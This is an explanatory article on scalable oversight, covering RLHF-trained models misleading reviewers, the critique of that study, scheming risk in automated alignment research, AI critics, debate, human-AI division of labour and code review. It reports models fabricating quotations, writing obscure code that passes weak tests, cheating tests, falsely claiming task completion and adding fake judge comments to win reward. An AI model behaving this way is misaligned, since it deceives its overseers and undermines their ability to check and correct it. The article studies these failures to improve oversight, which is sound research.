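The reviewer in the model also doesn't know how the assistant usually behaves. Someone who knew that the assistant always hides errors would recognise every empty log as a failure and value it at −8, so the assistant would no longer gain by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the reviewer reasons perfectly and knows the assistant's exact policy. Those conditions are unrealistic, but the result suggests that reviewers would benefit from knowing how a system usually behaves as well as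 seeing its latest output.

Another possible remedy is for the training software to correct for what the reviewer can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed to find the best policy. The corrected method found it in three of them, though the team attributes one of the three to luck. To use the method, developers need to know exactly what the reviewer would believe after seeing each record, and no developer knows this about a real person. Even this knowledge may not be enough. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so no number of comparisons can show whether the reviewer would mind the difference.

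### Reviewers with three or ten minutes

The reviewer that Lang and colleagues describe can't see everything but always has enough time and skill. In a study published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues tested people with limited time and skill. They measured how well students judge programs, and also compared how often people accepted a model's wrong outputs before and after RLHF.

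One task was to answer questions about long passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words). The model picked one of two given answers and argued for it. The other task was to write short programs that solve difficult puzzles. The team used Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs, both with about 7 billion weights. Before RLHF, the team trained each model to imitate good examples.

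For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward came from the two simplest tests, which the team used as a stand-in for reviewers.

The reviewers were 10 students with programming experience and 35 freelancers, including teachers, writers and editors. The team had tried out 20 students and 45 freelancers and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. For each task, reviewers judged outputs for 250 questions or puzzles without knowing whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

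| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the study, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

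The last row of the table gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as right. The team calculated it only for questions or puzzles that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which ones it got wrong. In the first column, reviewers' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

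The reviewers used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reviewers in the two question experiments and for 90% in the programming one, which means the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

### What convinced them

Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question was whether redirecting money towards free academic journals would improve publications or raise publishers' funds. The trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. A reviewer accepted this answer, citing the statistics. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and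 ended by defending the other, which exposed the error.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated branching, so reviewers relied more on their own tests. In one puzzle, the untrained model wrote a clear program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a reviewer tried. The trained model's program was tangled and passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the reviewer wrote. Training had rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, and the model also got better at passing simple tests that were not used in training.

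As a check, the team also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This supports their view that flaws in the reward had made the outputs misleading.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal signals. In earlier research, a probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting sabotage by a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. A similar probe did little better than chance on their model. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may miss errors that training makes convincing by accident.

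### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they dispute whether it represents ordinary RLHF. When they ran the original code for the questions with the general reward, they reproduced the pattern Wen and colleagues had reported, in which the learned reward rises while accuracy falls. They also found that the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

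The code suggested an explanation. Llama 2 can read only about 4,000 tokens at once, so some passages had to be shortened, but the code cut each one to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and for about 86–88% of the questions it judged that it was not. The reward models were not given the passage at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it can still learn to sound right. The original paper mentioned neither limitation.

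Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. As training raised the learned reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute all the original mismatch between reward and accuracy to the missing text, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore have affected the mismatch too. No people judged that version's outputs, so it may still have become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

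*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long passage either. Chandna and colleagues object that in the earlier research that inspired this design, the judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

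The critics have the better case about the model's own input, because no sensible developer would train a model to answer questions about a story it can't read. The original team has a reasonable point about the reward, because most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage and the reviewers had three minutes.

The critique does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. It does weaken the claim that standard RLHF causes this by default. The experiment shows only that a model can become better at misleading people when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

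The programming result is harder to dismiss as a bug. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward gave full marks to a program that passed two simple tests, even if it failed all the others. A developer with 34 tests would use all of them, so the result applies mainly to work for which only a few weak tests exist.

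The study's numbers are also weak evidence about current systems, which are far more capable than a model with 7 billion weights. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but it might defend them more persuasively. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the reviewers' skill, so they can't say how much an extra hour or a professional programmer would have helped.

### When AI systems do the research

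More time and skill would help a reviewer with a reading question, since the answer is in the passage. But for some questions, even experts with plenty of time have no reliable way to check the answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, deals with such questions. It examines a plan to have AI systems do more and more of the research into making AI safe.

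Under this plan, each generation of AI systems would help people decide whether the next was safe to use. The research would end with an estimate of the probability that the next system was not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be confidently wrong even if none of the systems doing the research was scheming.

Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Training a system on human approval of such work removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

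Suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they catch 50 and miss 50. If training then reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. At the same rates, reviewers catch about 9 of these and miss 41.

The training has helped, because the system now makes half as many errors and fewer errors get past review. But reviewers used to catch half of all errors and now catch only 18%. Someone who finds 9 errors and assumes the old rate still holds will expect about 9 more, when there are 41. Reviewers could also miss more errors if the system produces much more research than people did, or if training makes its remaining errors more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

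AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could detect from the file name that it is in a test, and might then behave differently.

### Errors that occur together

Bowkis and colleagues also expect related AI systems to make correlated errors. Copies of one model share its weights and training data, and systems trained with the same reward model share that model's biases. Human reviewers also share biases, as those who all missed the ibuprofen problem did.

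Shared assumptions matter when someone combines many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Each study's 10% estimate may be correct, but treating the studies as independent would make someone too confident that the system is safe.

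Scientists have shared errors of this kind before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects such mistakes, but they argue that it may not work for the safety of very powerful AI, because people might find the error only after they have started using a dangerous system.

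### What researchers have measured, and a reply

The paper presents an argument and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites measurements of how often AI systems produce misleading work. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. These figures come from the companies' own reports and measure how often the models misbehave, not how often reviewers fail to notice.

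There is less evidence for the two central claims. To test whether optimisation concentrates errors where reviewers miss them, researchers would have to measure how often reviewers catch equally serious errors before and after training. Wen and colleagues' study comes closest to doing this, but it has the faults that Chandna and colleagues found. To test the claim about correlation, researchers would have to compare how often AI systems make the same mistakes as each other with how often human researchers do. Bowkis and colleagues base that claim on what the systems have in common and do not measure how much their errors overlap. They propose several experiments that could help, including one in which some researchers have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and others try to find them.

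They also concede that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, because current models often state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

The best reply to their argument is that training doesn't have to depend on what a reviewer notices at first glance. A developer can reward results that someone has reproduced, predictions that came true and code that passes hidden tests. Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment supports this, because the model learned to be right once its reward could depend on the facts. Reviewers can also use tools such as AI critiques and debate. Human research also has hidden and shared errors, so AI research only has to do better than human research. An AI's work may be easier to check in some ways, since a developer can run the same study again with an unrelated model.

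This reply is convincing for most research, including much research on AI safety. An error in a statistical analysis or a piece of software is usually found when someone else tries to use the result. The reply is weaker for questions such as whether a new system would behave well if it controlled something important. Researchers can test the system in simulations and low-stakes work, but they still have to judge whether its behaviour there predicts what it would do with real power. They can't check that judgement against an outcome until someone gives the system that power.

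## Helping reviewers with critiques, debate and shared work

An expert could take weeks to certify that a 50-page proof is correct, but may need only minutes to check a claim that one line doesn't follow from the line before it. Methods of *scalable oversight* use this difference to help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

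Suppose a model claims that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629. A reviewer has to check every column to confirm the total. If a critic says that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4, the reviewer only has to check that 5 + 9 makes 14 and that nothing carries over from the column to the right. The reviewer can then reject the total without checking the remaining columns.

To test such methods, researchers need questions that they can grade but that participants can't easily answer. Bowman and colleagues let people talk to an unreliable chatbot while answering such questions. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did unaided.

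### Critics that point out faults

The sum above comes from Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For their main experiment, they trained a language model to summarise passages and to criticise summaries, by imitating people who had done both. In one example, a summary describes a story set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A reviewer can confirm this by finding the word "Minecraft" at the end of the story.

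Reviewers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more faults than reviewers who worked alone. When people had written summaries to mislead, reviewers with help also found the intended fault 50% more often. Most of the faults that reviewers with help reported came directly from the model, which supplied about as many as unaided reviewers found in total. Reviewers with help therefore seem to have found only about half as many faults of their own, perhaps because they left some of the searching to the model.

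An AI critic can also report faults that don't exist. The model had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so the team also trained it to estimate whether a summary had any faults and whether a critique was valid. The team's measurements also suggested that a model can detect a bad answer without explaining what is wrong with it, and a reviewer can only check the faults that the critique describes.

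In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the method to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mostly on code with planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

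In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's location started with that name. CriticGPT flagged that the check would also accept files from a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2". A programmer who had missed the flaw could confirm it almost immediately.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code where ChatGPT had made the errors itself, people preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless".

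CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to contain both more real bugs and more false ones. Some contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, deleting comments more often than they added new ones. Together, these contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms, which only required checking specific claims.

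*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used weaker language models as the reviewers. One model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

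In the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested so few pairings. They also found that letting the two sides reply to each other did not measurably help, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with fewer resources.

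### Dividing the cases between people and AI

A developer can give people only the cases where they are likely to do better than an AI, instead of helping them with every case. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate, and the researchers scored both against careful human labels.

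The AI checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it picked out the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its final verdict was the most common one among the runs that followed the required format, and its confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict. For example, if all 50 runs followed the format and 30 gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 60%.

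The AI was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised the number of correct verdicts from about 169 to about 200. The other 1,638 verdicts stayed the same, so accuracy over the full set rose by only 1.6 points.

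| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people judging those cases using the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

This division of work requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If the AI is confident but wrong, no person reviews the case. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

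### Help that people trust too much

The team then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain cases, and compared each with no help. The displays combined the AI's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence in different ways, and different people tested each version. Without help, individuals were right 69.3% of the time. The only version that significantly improved this showed the search results and evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised accuracy to 73.3%.

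People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than people without help when the AI was wrong, which largely cancelled out the benefit. They showed *over-reliance*, trusting an assistant more than its accuracy justifies, even though the page repeatedly warned them that the information could be misleading.

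Showing only the evidence and search results avoided this problem. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong, though the second change could be due to chance. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Similarly, a reviewer checking the answer to the man with the sore back would be better off seeing a drug reference's entry on warfarin than an AI's verdict that ibuprofen is safe.

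In another version, people saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. This did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. People may have ignored the text because this version had twice as much of it as the next longest. The AI had also never been trained to argue for both sides.

The 91.3% in the table came from a later experiment with the evidence display. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join again. By a third round, the same pool of people had become much better at the task, and individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. When these practised people judged the uncertain cases without help, the combined system reached 90.3%.

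*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) later found a similar pattern in 122 cases where an AI had low confidence, of which the AI got only 46 right. A form of help that exposed people to the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they adopted its answer more often than not. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) concludes from this research that the main limit is how developers choose cases for people and what help they give them, not how accurate people are by themselves.

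### What happened when people judged debates

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it.

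In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned these flights, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research but decided the flights were not viable.

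The judge first picked a statement and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. After reading the debate, the judge chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so they could not learn from earlier ones.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
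| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the last three rows were statistically significant. The percentages in the two voting rows are for group decisions, not individual ones. The researchers calculated them from the answers of people who had already judged debates, so these rows are not separate experiments.

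In the weighted vote, more confident judges count for more. If two judges with confidences of 30 and 40 choose one answer and a third with a confidence of 90 chooses the other, the third judge wins. This helps if confident judges are more often right, which they were after reading a debate. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

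### How much better than guessing

The low starting scores were partly deliberate. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, wrote plausible false statements, and arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with a mistaken general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This let them measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

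The design explains a starting score near 50%, but the debate group started lower, at 41.3%. Some of the difference may be chance, since the consultancy group started at 51.3%. If so, the 16-point rise overstates the effect of debate, because people who guessed both times would, on average, move from 41% back towards 50% without learning anything.

The judges' 57.6% accuracy after the debate is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The percentages are consistent with 38 of the 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate improved judgements in this group, but weak evidence that a single person who reads a short debate can be relied on.

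Voting was more useful than discussion. A majority vote of three judges was right 62.5% of the time, close to the roughly 61% expected if the judges were independent and each right 57.6% of the time. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not help, as accuracy in those groups was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The researchers also tried weaker AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most other models did not improve significantly, and the small model Gemma-3-4b fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from debate than people did. Voting among AI judges did not significantly improve their accuracy.

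### Why debate experiments disagree

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge information they lack. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that they could quote but the judge could not read. Debate made both human and AI judges more accurate, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further.

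*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

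Consultancy is a weak comparison for debate. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge always accepts its argument, the judge will be right 50% of the time, however capable the consultant is. An ordinary chatbot gives its best answer, which is usually right more than half the time on questions it can handle. Beating a randomly assigned consultant therefore doesn't show that debate is better than asking a good chatbot. Elasky and colleagues made their comparison fairer by letting the model defend its own solution.

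The final scores in Carro and colleagues' experiment were 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. In groups of this size, a 9-point difference could easily arise by chance. The evidence that debate improved people's own answers is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

### Debate as a training signal

Debaters would adapt to the judge during training, which they did not do in those experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems and an AI judge. One model played two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

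When the team trained Alice without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to add fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost all her solutions. When she trained with Bob, she did not learn to do this, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The greater stability matters more than this small gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

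Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. When they made the judge weaker, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

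The study gives decent evidence that an opponent can make a flawed reward harder to exploit, but it tested only mathematics problems with definite answers, and the judge was an AI. Human judges have different weaknesses, and the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no training in exploiting them.

### When an answer survives criticism

For some questions, people may be unable to write an answer key or check a complete solution. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to compare AI models on such questions. It calls an answer *critique-resilient* if no critic points out an error that a person can verify with limited time and effort.

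The critic has to supply a *witness*, which is evidence that someone can check by reading a small part of the answer. For a proof, this could be a counterexample to one step. For a program, it could be a test that the program fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model writes a question and answers it. If any other model finds a confirmed fault in the question or the answer, the researchers discard the question.
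2. A second model answers the same question.
3. The first model accepts this answer or criticises it.
4. Other models rule on the criticism, sometimes after a short debate. If they disagree, people decide.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models on mathematics questions. The models' scores were stable and correlated with their results on conventional tests. This is good evidence that the method can rank models, but ranking is easier than certifying a particular answer because mistakes in individual verdicts can average out over many questions.

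A verified error shows that an answer is wrong. If the critics find no error, the answer may still contain one that other critics or more checking would find. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the critics expose 24 of them. Of the remaining 76 answers, 6 are wrong, or about 8%. If the errors are subtler and the critics expose only 6, then 24 of the remaining 94 answers are wrong, or about 26%. Reviewers would see fewer confirmed errors in the second case and might conclude that the answers were better. Adding more critics may not help much, because related models may miss the same errors.

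The definition also assumes that the person who checks a criticism never confirms a false one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out what happens when people make mistakes. In one example, an organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule, such as whether a speaker is free at a given time.

Suppose a bad schedule breaks one requirement in ten. A single random check then misses the problem 90% of the time, but 30 checks all miss it only about 4% of the time. Now suppose the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks on a good schedule. Over 30 checks, the organiser has a 26% chance of rejecting it. More checks therefore reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule but raise the chance of rejecting a good one. Using many small checks is worthwhile only if each one is easy enough to do accurately.

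### Arguments too tangled to judge

A debater who is wrong might make an argument so long or complicated that nobody can find the mistake. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be correct. A judge who checks any single step will almost certainly find nothing wrong, but the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to attack.

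Marro and colleagues deal with part of this problem by letting critics object that an answer is too obscure to check. The answer loses if the person agrees that it leaves out an important step or would take too long to verify. This gives a model a reason to explain itself clearly. However, a correct answer can lose because nobody has found a simple way to explain it.

That rule doesn't help much when every step is clear and looks correct. Elasky and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, a theoretical method that aims to make such arguments less effective, but they did not test it. Splitting an argument among human judges also gave an unreliable combined verdict in a 2020 experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe. Each person saw only one step. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely.

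### Questions with no single error

Some bad answers contain no error that a critic can point to. An essay can be dull without any one sentence being at fault, and advice can mention every relevant consideration but give too much weight to the wrong one. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit subjective questions. It also has trouble with some mathematical claims. For example, if someone claims that a certain object exists but gives no example, no single counterexample can refute the claim.

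Critics can still help with parts of such answers. The critique about Minecraft pointed out an omission, which a reviewer could confirm even though no sentence in the summary was obviously wrong. A critic could also point out that advice about leaving a job never mentions health insurance. The reviewer would still have to decide how much that omission matters, which a critic can't settle by pointing to a line.

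A critic rewarded for objecting may always find something to object to. Bob learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of mathematics problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The judge can often see that such a complaint doesn't affect the answer to a mathematics problem, but it is much harder to tell a quibble from a serious objection when the question is about values. On questions about values, critics are therefore more useful for finding factual errors and omissions than for deciding which answer is best.

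### The judge's own biases

An AI could also win by appealing to a judge's biases. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to change people's minds. When people were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether they argued for something true or false. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. This is a serious problem for scalable oversight, since people need the most help with questions they are unsure about.

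Debate is meant to counter this by giving the other side an equally persuasive advocate. Carro and colleagues' results offer some support. Judges who started with less confidence improved more, but the difference was only about 4 points and was not statistically significant.

Giving confident judges more weight has a similar problem. In the persuasion experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence before talking to the AI. Confidence was more informative after people had read a debate. The most confident judges in Carro and colleagues' study were then right about three-quarters of the time. Developers who weight votes by confidence should therefore wait until after the debate to ask judges how confident they are, and use questions with known answers to check that confidence still predicts accuracy.

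Voting can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Carro and colleagues chose which statements the debaters in their experiment defended. A system that could choose its own claims might pick ones that most people already want to believe. The team notes that its results describe how judges do on average, not against claims chosen to exploit them.

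## Automatic graders and the people who check them

Critiques and debates help people judge outputs, but AI systems produce more than people can read, so most outputs never have a human judge. Developers therefore leave much of the grading to software, and people check the software instead.

Programming has unusually good records of this change. When programmers edit a company's code, they submit their edits as a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

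By April 2026, the 564 developers who were active for at least three months were submitting an average of about 44 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

AI tools took over much of the work of code review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at about half.

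### What the flat rates show

Two common measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepts, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier change declined slightly.

The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality because it also depends on the quality of the code. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers reject only the faulty ones, all of them, so 90% merge. If the faulty share doubles to 20% and reviewers catch only half of the faulty changes, 90% still merge, but one in nine merged changes is faulty.

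Reverts are better evidence, since careless reviewing should let through more code that somebody later has to undo. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, which seems right. But people only revert a change if they notice a fault in it, and security holes or tangled code that is harder to maintain can go unnoticed for years. The company also did its own labelling of which changes were AI-written, and may have used AI for safer changes.

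There is some evidence that reviewers took AI-written code seriously. After adjusting for author, month and size, the team found that it received about 9% more human comments than other code and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing it.

Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, the typical project merged almost nothing without a review. Projects that did skip reviews skipped them more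 often for AI-written tests (69%) than for AI-written bug fixes (25%), which suggests that they were saving human attention for riskier changes.

### Fixed checks repeat their authors' mistakes

The simplest automatic grader is a fixed check, such as an answer key or a set of tests for a program. A person chooses the tasks, words them and decides what counts as right. The check can then grade any number of outputs without the person's help. A confident tone or a long explanation has no effect on the grade. But if the person made a mistake, the check repeats it for every output.

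SWE-bench Verified is a good example because people had put a lot of work into checking it. AI companies widely used this set of 500 programming problems to measure progress. Each problem comes from a real bug in a public software project, and a model passes if its fix passes tests the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove the unfair ones, which left these 500.

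The 2026 audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that many unfair problems had survived. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and insisted on one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
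- 18.8% had tests that were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The problem described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- 5.1% had other faults.

These 82 or so problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and the remaining gap to 100% was largely due to these problems rather than a lack of skill.

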